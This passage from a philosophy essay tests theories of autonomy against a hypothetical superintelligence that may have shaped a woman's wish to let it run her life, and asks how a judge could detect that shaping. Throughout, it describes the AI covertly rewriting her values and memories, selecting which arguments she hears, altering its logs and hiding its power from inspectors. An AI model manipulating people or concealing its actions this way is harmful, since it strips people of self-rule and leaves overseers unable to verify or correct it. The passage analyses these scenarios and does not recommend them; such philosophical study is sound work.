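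Nobody threatened Ana in the version with the selected arguments or the one with the designed upbringing, but in both the judge must decide what counts as manipulation, which Oshana lists among the external obstacles to autonomy. The designed upbringing is also harder to judge because no child has authority over her own life, so every child forms her first values while other people have power over her.

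### Whether unused power is enough to defeat autonomy

Garnett imagines a man who inherits a slave. The man has no interest in owning slaves but feels pressure not to free this one, so he mostly lets the slave live as he likes. Garnett argues that the slave still seriously lacks autonomy, because any freedom he has depends on his master's inclinations, and the law would support the master if those inclinations changed. Ana is in much the same position if the mind could alter her but chooses not to. Like the Taliban Woman, she can follow her plan of life only because somebody else allows it.

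This argument concerns how secure Ana's position is. It does not show that her wish came from someone else, and in the case of unused power, the wish came from her. Similarly, the slave's love of music does not become his master's just because the master could forbid it.

However, power can shape a preference without anyone exercising it. Garnett describes a woman whose husband flies into violent rages when his desires go unsatisfied. He hardly thinks about her and is not trying to make her do anything, but she arranges her life around his wishes because she has no reasonable alternative. If Ana knows what the digital mind can do, she might similarly decide that letting it run her life is safer than risking its displeasure. Her wish would then be a response to its power, even though the mind did nothing. A judge assessing an apparent case of unused power should find out whether Ana knew of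 the power and whether it was one of her reasons.

Another problem is that the argument covers so many people. A superintelligence that could rewrite Ana could presumably also rewrite her neighbours and people who have never heard of it. If even unused power over people takes away their autonomy, none of them is autonomous. But Dworkin thought an adequate theory must count most ordinary adults as autonomous. One could reply that he had ordinary circumstances in mind, and that living under the power of such a machine would be as far from ordinary as living under a slave-owner.

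The ability to interfere with someone cannot be enough to make her less autonomous. Ana's neighbour may be strong enough to lock her in his cellar, but nobody thinks that his strength reduces her autonomy. He knows that he faces police, courts and other neighbours, while the slave's master faces no such restraints. Power threatens Ana's independence when nothing reliably restrains it, so effective limits on the digital mind could change the verdict about her autonomy.

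A promise from the mind would not be such a limit, because Ana would still depend on its good will. A law would do more, but only if somebody could detect a breach and stop it. That would be difficult with the overnight edit, because Ana would notice nothing wrong and would defend the result. Enforcement would need records the mind could not alter and inspectors it could not rewrite. Cutting off its access to her brain would be more dependable against the edit but would do nothing about selected arguments. For those, she would need advisers the mind does not control.

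Whoever enforces the limits also gains power. An agency that can switch off a superintelligence may well be able to interfere with Ana, so on Oshana's theory she would need protection from the agency too. Courts and elections are the usual ways to hold such power accountable to the people under it, but they would probably have to be much stronger than they are now if the agency relied on a second digital mind to watch the first.

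### Garnett's view of autonomy as resistance to other wills

Garnett thinks Oshana's list of requirements leads to an attractive account but lacks a principle to explain why these items belong on it. He replaces the list with a single property: a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. This builds on his earlier article *Taking the Self out of Self-Rule* (2011), which proposes that people are self-ruled only when others do not rule them. On this approach, we can decide whether Ana governs herself without first identifying her authentic self.

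Garnett counts only some successful influences as subjection. A threat subjects a person to the threatener's will only if refusing would be unreasonable and she would not endorse what the threatener is doing. Someone who directly changes a person's preferences subjects her to his will only if she would not endorse his intention and means if she knew about them. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but he would be if she secretly gave him a desire to buy her book as well.

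Garnett adds that the endorsement does not count if earlier subjection produced it. The edited Ana would gladly endorse what the mind did, but the mind produced her gladness, so a judge has to go back to her attitudes before that night. Garnett denies that this makes his account circular. The judge may have to keep going back through earlier influences, but the search must end because nobody has performed infinitely many actions. It ends either with something that nobody intentionally influenced or with an influence that the person did not endorse.

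The selected arguments are harder to judge. Garnett says that persuading people with good reasons does not usually amount to ruling them, because most people are happy for others to try. He makes an exception for a parent who does not want anyone to convince him that his missing child is dead. By this standard, the judgment depends on whether Ana, before the arguments began, would have endorsed the mind's plan to bring her to want its guidance. She had run her own affairs for years, so she probably would not have, and this would be true even if the arguments were sound.

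For the designed upbringing, the search leads back to a baby who had endorsed nothing. Garnett accepts that everyone is to some degree subject to the wills of parents and teachers, and he uses two invented schools to show how the degree can vary. Indoctrination High instils beliefs that its pupils never question, while Enlightened College also teaches its pupils to criticise and revise the beliefs it instils. Enlightened College's graduates are more autonomous, partly because a person has more control over someone else the more likely he makes the result, and their teachers made it only somewhat likely that a pupil would act on a given belief as an adult.

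This suggests a reason why the accuracy of the mind's forecasts might matter to Ana's autonomy. Critical thinking protects the graduates of Enlightened College because their teachers cannot foresee where it will lead. A superintelligence might foresee it. It could send Ana to the better school, let her question everything, and still make her adult wish for guidance almost certain. On Garnett's view she would then be far more subject to its will than any child is to her parents' wills, although she would think as critically as her classmates. (A mind that merely predicted her wish, without arranging anything, would have no control over it.)

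Garnett's theory is an account of global autonomy, and he says it is not designed to settle whether a particular choice is autonomous. But his definition of subjection does cover particular influences, so one can apply it to Ana's wish and apply his wider theory to Ana herself. The two verdicts can conflict. He holds that an easily manipulated person is not autonomous even if nobody happens to manipulate her, while a person who is very hard to manipulate may be highly autonomous even if she falls under someone's will on one isolated occasion. In the case of unused power, nobody imposed Ana's wish on her, but she lacks autonomy as a person. If the mind edited her once and was then destroyed, she could be a highly autonomous person with one wish that is not her own.

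Garnett thinks that legal protection, confidence in one's own competence, and critical reflection make people hard to manipulate. He sets aside traits that would help only against "super-powered manipulators", because as far as we know people do not face any. Ana does face one, and it could undermine her confidence as easily as it could predict her reflection, so she would have to rely mostly on legal and physical protection. Garnett requires only sufficient resistance, but an unprotected human facing a superintelligence might not come close to any reasonable threshold.

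### Theories that restrict what a person may want

A judge could ignore power and look at the content of Ana's wish, as strong substantive theorists do. Hill makes this kind of complaint about the Deferential Wife. Susan Babbitt argues that the wife has an objective interest in an autonomous life, but her sense of herself prevents her from choosing it. Sonya Charles excludes only false beliefs that lead to subordination and help to perpetuate oppression.

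The case for such restrictions is strongest when nothing in a person's history looks unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her looks. She might endorse this idea on reflection, and she learned it the same way as her other values. If something is still wrong with her autonomy, it seems to lie in what she values. Someone who objects to Ana's designed upbringing but finds no fault with its methods might say the same of Ana.

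However, these theories are bad at detecting engineered preferences. A theory that excludes preferences for subservience would probably rule out Ana's wish in all five versions, even if she formed it alone after years of thought. If the theory considered only content, her wish to farm would count as autonomous even after an overnight edit, since planting her own vegetables isn't subservient. So would a fierce love of independence that the mind had written into her. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, proposes a self-respect condition and applies it to a brainwashed cult member as well as a subservient wife. This condition may work for cults that humiliate their members, but the mind can leave Ana's self-respect intact.

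Garnett raises a deeper objection in *Ghost-Written Lives*. People's minds are so varied that almost any value could belong to someone's deepest self, so a theory that defines autonomy as rule by the self cannot exclude deference in itself. If the theory drops that definition, its defenders have to explain why holding false values is a failure to govern oneself rather than just governing oneself badly. A woman who believes she should sell herself into servitude tomorrow may well be governing herself today, even if she may not do so for long.

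### Dependence that a person chooses

A monk who vows obedience lets his abbot decide where he lives and what work he does, and Ana wants roughly the same from the mind. He may have chosen this life after years of reflection and may regard it as the best decision he ever made. By Oshana's test, he still lacks autonomy as long as the abbot really has that power over him. Many people find this verdict insulting, and the philosopher Andrea Westlund raises a similar complaint about the Taliban Woman. Westlund thinks that a woman who is prepared to answer her critics may be autonomous even if she accepts subordination and their arguments never persuade her. Her standard would count the monk as autonomous, but it would also count the edited Ana, who would answer questions about her wish patiently and at length.

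Garnett describes a soldier who has always dreamed of serving her country, freely enlists, and then lives under military discipline that she cannot escape. She has autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy in it, which Garnett calls being "autonomously nonautonomous". The monk's case is similar. Oshana can be right that his life in the monastery lacks autonomy, while his decision to enter it still deserves the respect due to any autonomous choice. The same could be true of Ana if she formed her wish herself, but if an overnight edit produced it, she would lack autonomy in the choice as well as in the life.

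It also matters what Ana would be deferring to. Garnett distinguishes following someone's expert judgement from following that person's will. A doctor recommends one medicine, but her patient discovers an email showing that she wants to harm him and thinks a different medicine would be best. If he respects her expertise, he will take the one she thinks best, not the one she wants him to take. The Deferential Wife, by contrast, treats the fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason in itself, whatever he wants. Garnett argues that this puts her under another person's rule even though nobody forces her.

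Ana's friend could ask her to imagine a similar case, in which the mind said it judged one flat better for her but wanted her to take another. If she would take the flat it judged better, she is treating the mind as an expert, which need not reduce her autonomy (though Garnett allows that some deference to experts does). If she would take whichever flat the mind wanted, it is directing her life in the way that troubles Garnett. Her actual reasons may be hard to discover, because a persuasive mind could give her independent grounds for everything it wants. Garnett advises watching over time whether her choices follow the reasons or only the other party's preferences.

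He also concludes that deliberately giving someone a disposition to defer in this way is wrong unless something justifies it, because it harms her by making a fully self-directed life impossible. This conclusion would apply to a mind that trained Ana to obey from childhood, even if the mind meant well and the resulting wish to obey were as much her own as anything else she learned.

### Whether Oshana's test invites paternalism

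Oshana's test denies autonomy to slaves, obedient monks and deferential wives. If autonomy protects adults from paternalism, the test seems to expose all of them to interference. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that theories like Oshana's lead to perverse conclusions when people use them to limit paternalism, because oppressed people are the ones whose social conditions fall short of what the theories require. The result would be even stranger if unused power defeats autonomy, because a superintelligence could then remove everyone's protection just by existing.

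In a related objection, Christman argues that Oshana builds an egalitarian political ideal into her definition, so that no other political arrangement is compatible with personal autonomy. This would make her theory perfectionist, meaning that it favours a particular view of how people should live.

Oshana does not think the concept of autonomy has to determine whom to protect from paternalism. Her 2014 chapter treats autonomy as a condition to which people have a moral and legal right. Someone who lacks it then has a claim against those who keep her from it, and her lack of it gives nobody permission to manage her. Oshana also argues that a commitment to autonomy is a commitment to feminism. This argument accepts much of Christman's description of her view but denies that what he describes is a fault. In 2015 she replied to critics in "Is Social-Relational Autonomy a Plausible Ideal?", a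 chapter of *Personal Autonomy and Social Oppression*. If her conception is an ideal, people can fall short of it and still have the basic autonomy that entitles them to make their own decisions.

That reading answers the charge of paternalism, but if the test describes an ideal that Ana fails to reach, perhaps along with everyone else, her friend cannot use it to decide whether to respect her wish.

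Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, is less conciliatory. He grants that theories like Oshana's are perfectionist but thinks their perfectionism is thin and harmless. Stoljar, who also rejects Christman's argument, compares such theories to the work of Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous life requires adequate options and that the state should provide them. Humphries answers the objection that the standard is too high by saying that many people really do lack autonomy, which is a problem with the world rather than the theory. He would presumably say the same of people who live under an unrestrained superintelligence. This seems reasonable as a claim about their political position, but it doesn't follow that none of their preferences are their own.

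Humphries also argues that such theories are hostile to paternalism, because a paternalist needs the kind of power over others that these theories condemn. An official who took permanent charge of Ana's life to rescue her from the mind would leave her no more autonomous than before. Christman (2014), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, argues that a person's autonomy can depend on what the would-be paternalist does. Ana may become better able to govern herself if her friend helps her think through her wish, but if the friend treats her as incompetent, she may lose confidence in her own judgment and depend on the mind even more.

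Limits on the digital mind avoid most of this difficulty because they restrain the mind and leave Ana's decisions to her. They would frustrate her only if she wanted to give up her decisions permanently and the law forbade the mind to accept. Garnett thinks that a person who wants someone else to direct her life falls short of a self-directed life whether or not she gets her wish, since she either lives under another's direction or has to direct her life against her wishes. A rule that let Ana follow the mind's guidance and withdraw at any time would deny her only a permanent arrangement, and it would protect her if she later reconsidered.

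## Comparing the verdicts when the shaping cannot be observed

The table below shows what each theory's verdict would be if a judge knew exactly what the digital mind had done to Ana. It assumes that she is content with her wish in every version and that she consented freely to the agreed change. Oshana's test has two rows because its verdict depends on whether anything restrains the mind. Both rows concern Ana's autonomy as a person, not whether one wish is her own.

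| Theory | Overnight edit | Selected arguments | Designed upbringing | Agreed change | Unused power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Pass: she is satisfied with the wish | Pass: she is satisfied | Pass: she is satisfied | Pass: she is satisfied | Pass: she is satisfied |
| Dworkin (1981) | Fail: rewriting produced her endorsement | Unsettled: did the selection subvert her reflection? | Unsettled: did her upbringing subvert her reflection or train it? | Pass: nothing subverted her consent | Pass: nobody interfered |
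| Christman (1991) | Fail: she would have resisted | Unsettled: how much of the process must she consider? | Unsettled: would she object to it as an adult? | Pass: she chose the process | Pass: there was nothing to resist |
| Christman (2009) | Unsettled: do rewritten standards distort her reflection? | Unsettled: would she feel steered? | Unsettled: would the plan alienate her? | Pass: she is at ease with the result | Pass: she does not repudiate the wish |
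| Mele | Fail: the edit bypassed her judgment | Pass: she judged each argument | Pass: she had no earlier judgment to bypass | Pass: she arranged the bypassing | Pass: nothing bypassed her judgment |
| Oshana, mind unrestrained | Fail: the mind can interfere at will | Fail: it can interfere at will | Fail: it can interfere at will | Fail: it can interfere at will | Fail: it can interfere at will |
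| Oshana, mind restrained | Fail: the edit produced her values | Unsettled: was the selection manipulation? | Unsettled: was the plan manipulation? | Pass: she consented freely | Pass: nobody has power over her |

Only Oshana objects to the agreed change or to unused power, and only while nothing restrains the mind. The theories disagree mainly about the overnight edit. Frankfurt considers only Ana's present attitudes, and the mind wrote the ones that matter. Mele, Dworkin and the early Christman consider what happened that night, which the mind can hide but can no longer change. The edited Ana judges her own history under Christman's later theory, so it can give a different verdict on the same night from his earlier one.

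Dworkin's row matches the last row because Oshana's condition about how people form their values has much the same effect as his procedural independence. Across these five versions, the two theories disagree only about power.

The unsettled cells differ in what it would take to settle them. Dworkin's and Oshana's need a definition of subversion or manipulation, which even a complete recording of every conversation Ana ever had with the mind would not provide. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes the same problem among AI researchers, who disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.) In most cases, Christman's later test needs only a fact about Ana, which somebody could learn by telling her what happened and watching her reaction. For the overnight edit, it also needs a definition of distortion.

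Only Mele's test both rejects the overnight edit and gives a definite answer in every other case. It does this by accepting any preference that went through Ana's own judgment, however carefully the superintelligence had planned the outcome.

### What a judge would have to find out

In real life, nobody would tell the judge which version was true. Weimer sorts theories of autonomy by whether a judge must examine the person's present mental structure, her actual history or, for Christman's later theory, how she would respond in an imagined situation. Oshana's test adds the balance of power between Ana and the mind.

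The superintelligence has little reason to fake Ana's present satisfaction with her wish, because if it makes her satisfied, she really is satisfied and meets Frankfurt's condition. It would be faking only if it made her say she was satisfied when she was not, and a patient interviewer might notice that.

Even an honest person's state of mind is hard to establish. Diana Meyers, in Veltman and Piper's collection, considers social workers and doctors who must quickly decide whether to defer to someone's choice. She thinks it "fanciful if not downright comical" to expect them to apply Frankfurt's test, Christman's, or her own theory. They can more easily check whether the person gives sensible answers to questions about her choice, and Meyers is inclined to treat this as enough to protect the person from paternalism. That seems right for most patients, but the edited Ana would also answer such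 questions very well.

Examining a person's mind may not reveal that an attitude was implanted. Weimer discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that victims of mind control cannot reflect critically on their implanted attitudes. Weimer replies that a controller could make the new values so central that the victim mostly uses them to judge her other attitudes and seldom judges the values themselves. If the controller does this well, evidence of how Ana's attitudes were shaped has to come from outside her mind.

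For Mele, Dworkin and the early Christman, the judge needs that history. Ana's memories are poor evidence, because a mind that can rewrite her standards can presumably rewrite her memories too, and it probably also keeps the logs of its own activity. Old paper letters and the recollections of friends the mind has never had access to are better evidence, since it would have to alter all of them consistently. The traces also depend on how the mind shaped her. An overnight edit might show up as a sudden break in what Ana wrote and did. If the mind selected the arguments she heard, a full transcript might look like an ordinary conversation, because what matters is which arguments it left out and why. If it designed her upbringing, the plan might have been made thirty years ago and never written down.

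Christman's later test needs both the history of Ana's wish and a forecast of her reaction to it. If the history is unknown, the judge can describe several possible histories and ask her about each. If she would repudiate the wish only if the mind had edited her, the verdict depends on which history is true. If she would keep the wish under every history, the judge can apply the test without knowing which is true, though such a result is suspect for the reasons given against Christman.

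The mind's power over Ana is easier to observe than anything in her head. In the same collection, Oshana distinguishes serious insecurity from the ordinary kind by asking whether significant areas of a person's life are at risk, how hard it would be to challenge whoever threatens them, and what the person would lose in the struggle. Low-paid workers are one of her examples. Ana's friend could turn these questions into an experiment in which Ana cancels one of the mind's decisions, perhaps a lease, and sees whether she can still get at her money and find another flat. If she can, this shows only that the mind did not interfere on that occasion. It might be able to interfere but conceal that ability until it needs it.

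### A true verdict that nobody can check

Whether Ana's wish is autonomous is a different question from whether anyone can tell. Her wish fails Mele's test if the mind edited her, even if it destroyed every trace of the edit. If the mind left her alone, her wish passes, though she may have no way to prove it.

A similar distinction appears in welfare economics. According to a classical theorem, under suitable conditions, markets can produce any efficient distribution of goods once a government has redistributed wealth. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out seven conditions that must hold before institutions can certify such a result in an economy with a superintelligence. One rules out manipulation that nobody has priced or regulated, because such manipulation alters the preferences that economists would use to measure people's welfare. Another requires "verification-complete"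 observation, which means that any outcome that looks to the institutions just like the intended one must be either equally good for the people concerned or detectable as a violation.

The same condition is useful for judging Ana. If two histories leave the judge with identical evidence, the judge can certify a theory's verdict only if the theory treats them alike. Frankfurt's test meets this condition as long as the judge can establish that Ana is satisfied, because it then gives the same verdict on the overnight edit and the unused power. Mele's test doesn't, because it can give those two versions opposite verdicts even when they leave identical evidence. This doesn't show that Frankfurt is right about autonomy, since whether Ana is autonomous may depend on facts the judge cannot detect.

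Better inspectors might not solve the problem either. Perrier defines a superintelligent economy as one in which some AI system can do substantially more than the governing institutions can verify and respond to. In such an economy, a judge who relies on those institutions should expect to miss some of what the system has done.

### How much Ana's endorsement is worth as evidence

A judge who cannot observe the shaping can still estimate how likely it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people, like Ana, want the mind to make their major decisions, and that it shaped this wish in 200 of them. The prior chance of shaping is then 0.2. Of the other 800, 60 per cent (480 people) endorse their wish on reflection.

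If the mind is a strong shaper, able to secure endorsement 99 per cent of the time, then 198 of the 200 shaped people also endorse their wish. The chance that someone who endorses her wish is one of them is

P(shaped | endorses) = (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.198 / 0.678 ≈ 0.29.

Learning that Ana endorses her wish should therefore raise the judge's estimate of the chance of shaping from 0.2 to about 0.29. A weak shaper that secures endorsement only 30 per cent of the time would have 60 successes instead of 198. The chance of shaping would then be 60 out of 540, or about 0.11, so the same answer from Ana should lower the judge's estimate.

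The direction depends on whether the shaper gets people to endorse their wishes more or less often than they would unaided. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing human-like AI, holds that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. In this example, that is exactly true only if the shaper succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A judge who thought strong and weak shapers equally likely would estimate about 0.21, which is close to the same position.

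Even if the shaper were perfect, Ana's endorsement would raise the estimate only to 0.29, because so many of the people it left alone also endorse their wishes. If only 10 per cent of them did, her endorsement would raise the chance that a strong shaper had shaped her wish to about 0.71. The estimate also depends on the prior. If the mind had shaped half of the 1,000 people, her endorsement would raise the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.62.

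Hesitation is much stronger evidence. Only two of the people shaped by a strong shaper do not endorse their wish, compared with 320 of those it left alone, so if Ana is still undecided, the chance that it shaped her falls to about 0.006. She would fail Frankfurt's test because of the same doubts that make it likely the wish came from her. A cunning shaper could leave some of its subjects undecided to avoid suspicion, but it would then lack their endorsement.

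The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The prior of 0.2 applies to people who already have the wish. If the mind creates the wish in people who would never have had it, the prior must take account of this.
- The judge can tell whether Ana really endorses her wish.
- The mind has not also shaped the judge.
- Her endorsement counts as one piece of evidence, however often she repeats it, because a single edit could produce every answer.

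Steady endorsement over a year is a different observation, so it needs its own figures. If only 30 per cent of the people the mind left alone stayed content all year, while a strong shaper kept 99 per cent content, Ana's steady endorsement would raise the estimate to about 0.45.

Evidence from outside her mind can count for more than anything she says. Suppose her letters show a sharp change of view in a single week, and such a change is ten times as likely after shaping as without it. If the change is otherwise unrelated to whether she endorses the wish, combining the two facts raises the estimate for a strong shaper from 0.29 to about 0.80.

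These figures give the chance that the mind shaped Ana's wish, not the chance that the wish fails a given test. For Frankfurt, the shaping doesn't matter. For Mele, it matters only if it bypassed her judgment without her consent. If half of the shaped people underwent overnight edits and half heard selected arguments, and both methods worked equally well, the chance that Ana's wish fails Mele's test is about 0.15. For Dworkin, the chance is between 0.15 and 0.29, depending on how he would judge selected arguments.

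### Presuming that Ana is autonomous

Quante proposes a way of deciding whether someone is autonomous without a complete theory. He thinks philosophers cannot be sure they have identified every possible threat to autonomy, so they should stop trying to list its necessary and sufficient conditions. In his view, we should presume that a person is autonomous and question this if somebody gives sufficient reasons for doubt in her case. He says this practice ultimately rests on trust.

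This has advantages for Ana. A challenger can point to any kind of interference, including techniques that nobody had thought of when the theories were written. The presumption also protects her if she is undecided, because it does not require her to endorse her wish.

The weakness of Quante's default is that the most skilled shaper leaves the least evidence for challenging it. Quante bases the default on what people can generally do under normal circumstances, and living within reach of a superintelligence may not be normal. He also does not say how strong a reason for doubt must be. If it must make shaping more likely than not, then in the example above Ana's endorsement would not be a strong enough reason, but her letters would.

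### Presuming that she is not

Under the opposite rule, we would presume that a wish is not autonomous whenever someone or something able to shape the wish had access to the person. This removes the reward for hiding evidence, and it seems fair to the extent that the superintelligence's owner can keep records more easily than Ana can.

But it would make a great many mistakes. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every shaped wish lacks autonomy and that the judge has no evidence except endorsement. Of the 678 people who endorse their wish in the example with a strong shaper, Quante's presumption would wrongly accept 198, and the opposite presumption would wrongly reject 480. The second rule makes fewer mistakes only if the prior chance of shaping is above about 0.38. (Some mistakes are also worse than others. Wrongly accepting a wish to give up control for good may be worse than wrongly delaying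 it for a month.)

People whose preferences the superintelligence never shaped would find the presumption very hard to rebut, since they would have to prove that no shaping had occurred and their own testimony would count for little. An adverse verdict could also harm them. In Veltman and Piper's collection, Christman warns that a judgment about someone's autonomy, especially one recorded in an official file, can affect how well she governs herself.

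### Combining the tests

A judge might instead require a wish to pass every test. If Oshana's test were included, nobody within reach of an unrestrained mind could have an autonomous wish. Without it, the rule would still reject Ana's wish if she had formed it herself but was undecided, because she would fail Frankfurt's test. Accepting a wish that passes any one test is no better, because Frankfurt's test alone would admit all five versions.

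Agreement among the tests also counts for more when they draw on separate evidence. Ana's satisfaction, her calm reaction to her history and her good answers to critics all come from the mind that the edit rewrote, so together they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Letters, access records and a trial cancellation come from different sources and would be harder to fake consistently.

The tests are more useful if each is used for a different purpose. Frankfurt's can reveal that Ana is unhappy with her wish, which is a reason to investigate, though her passing it proves little. The investigator can use Mele's to decide what to look for in her history. Oshana's helps to show how dangerous a mistake would be, since an arrangement that Ana can cancel next week does less damage if the judge is wrong.

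Used this way, the tests fit best with a modified version of Quante's presumption. The mind's access to Ana would be sufficient reason to investigate but no reason to overrule her. The owner would have to show what the mind had done. If it could not, the authorities could forbid it to profit from her wish or make the arrangement permanent, and Ana would keep making the decisions she wanted to make. This would not detect a perfect edit, but it would limit what anyone gained from one, and an unedited Ana would not have to prove anything.

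### Degrees and dimensions

So far every verdict has been a pass or a fail. Catriona Mackenzie, in Veltman and Piper's collection, argues that autonomy has three dimensions, and that people can have more or less of each:

- self-determination, which means having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices;
- self-governance, which means having the skills to make choices that fit one's own values and commitments;
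- self-authorization, which means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life.

How much of each a person needs depends on context. Besides local and global autonomy, Mackenzie recognises autonomy within a single domain of life, such as work.

She treats Oshana's view as an account of self-determination. She thinks it is too strong as an account of self-governance, because people under severe constraint can still make plans and hold commitments that are their own. On this approach, Oshana's two rows belong in a separate table and no longer conflict with the others. In the case of unused power, Ana can have a lot of self-governance but little self-determination.

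The disagreement about the overnight edit remains, however. Mackenzie favours Christman's later theory of what makes a person's values authentic, so her account has the same difficulty as his when Ana is content after learning the truth. Self-authorization doesn't help much either. A superintelligence could easily leave the edited Ana confident of her right to run her life, while a woman who formed the same wish on her own might have done so because she had lost faith in herself.

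Killmister's 2017 book, *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, instead divides autonomy into four dimensions, according to a review by Mitchell-Yellin. Three are local and concern how coherent a person's values, beliefs and goals are, how well she deliberates and acts on her intentions, and whether those intentions fit her values. The fourth is global and concerns how far she takes on commitments at all. The contented slave and the deferential wife do well on the local dimensions and badly on the global one. They are in a "double bind" because they can improve on the local dimensions only by doing worse on the global one, and vice versa. Ana could end up in the same position if she left more of her goals to the mind over the years.

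A thorough edit can do better than a clumsy one on Killmister's local dimensions, as on Frankfurt's test, because it leaves Ana's values more coherent. Killmister admits that her theory cannot class thoroughly manipulated people as non-autonomous, and argues that its rivals can't either. She rejects a historical condition like Mele's because she thinks it would also exclude much of early education, including the part that develops the capacities autonomy requires. Mele could reply, as with the designed upbringing, that a small child has few such capacities to bypass.

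Mitchell-Yellin suggests that history might instead determine whether an attitude counts as a value. To value something is partly to be disposed to respond to how it fares, in line with one's judgments about its worth. If a person has such a disposition only once she has shown it over time, nobody can hypnotise her into valuing something instantly. Ana would then wake up after the edit inclined towards guidance but not yet valuing it. This would explain why the first morning seems so alien, but after a year of living by the inclination she would value guidance, even though the mind had produced every step. A glass is also fragile before anyone drops it, so it is doubtful that a disposition has to show itself before it exists.

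Treating autonomy as a matter of degree does help with the selected arguments. A judge could say that the more the selection left out, the less autonomous it made Ana, without deciding whether it subverted her reflection. The judge would still need a threshold of autonomy for respecting her wish, which could reasonably be lower for a one-year lease than for a permanent transfer of control.

However, a degree of autonomy is not a probability. If the judge knows that the mind withheld some of the arguments, Ana's wish may be partly autonomous, and hearing the missing arguments could make it more so. If the judge thinks there is a 0.29 chance that the mind edited her, that does not make her wish 71 per cent autonomous. The wish either passes or fails Mele's test, and somebody would have to look for the records to find out which, since more arguments would not help the judge.
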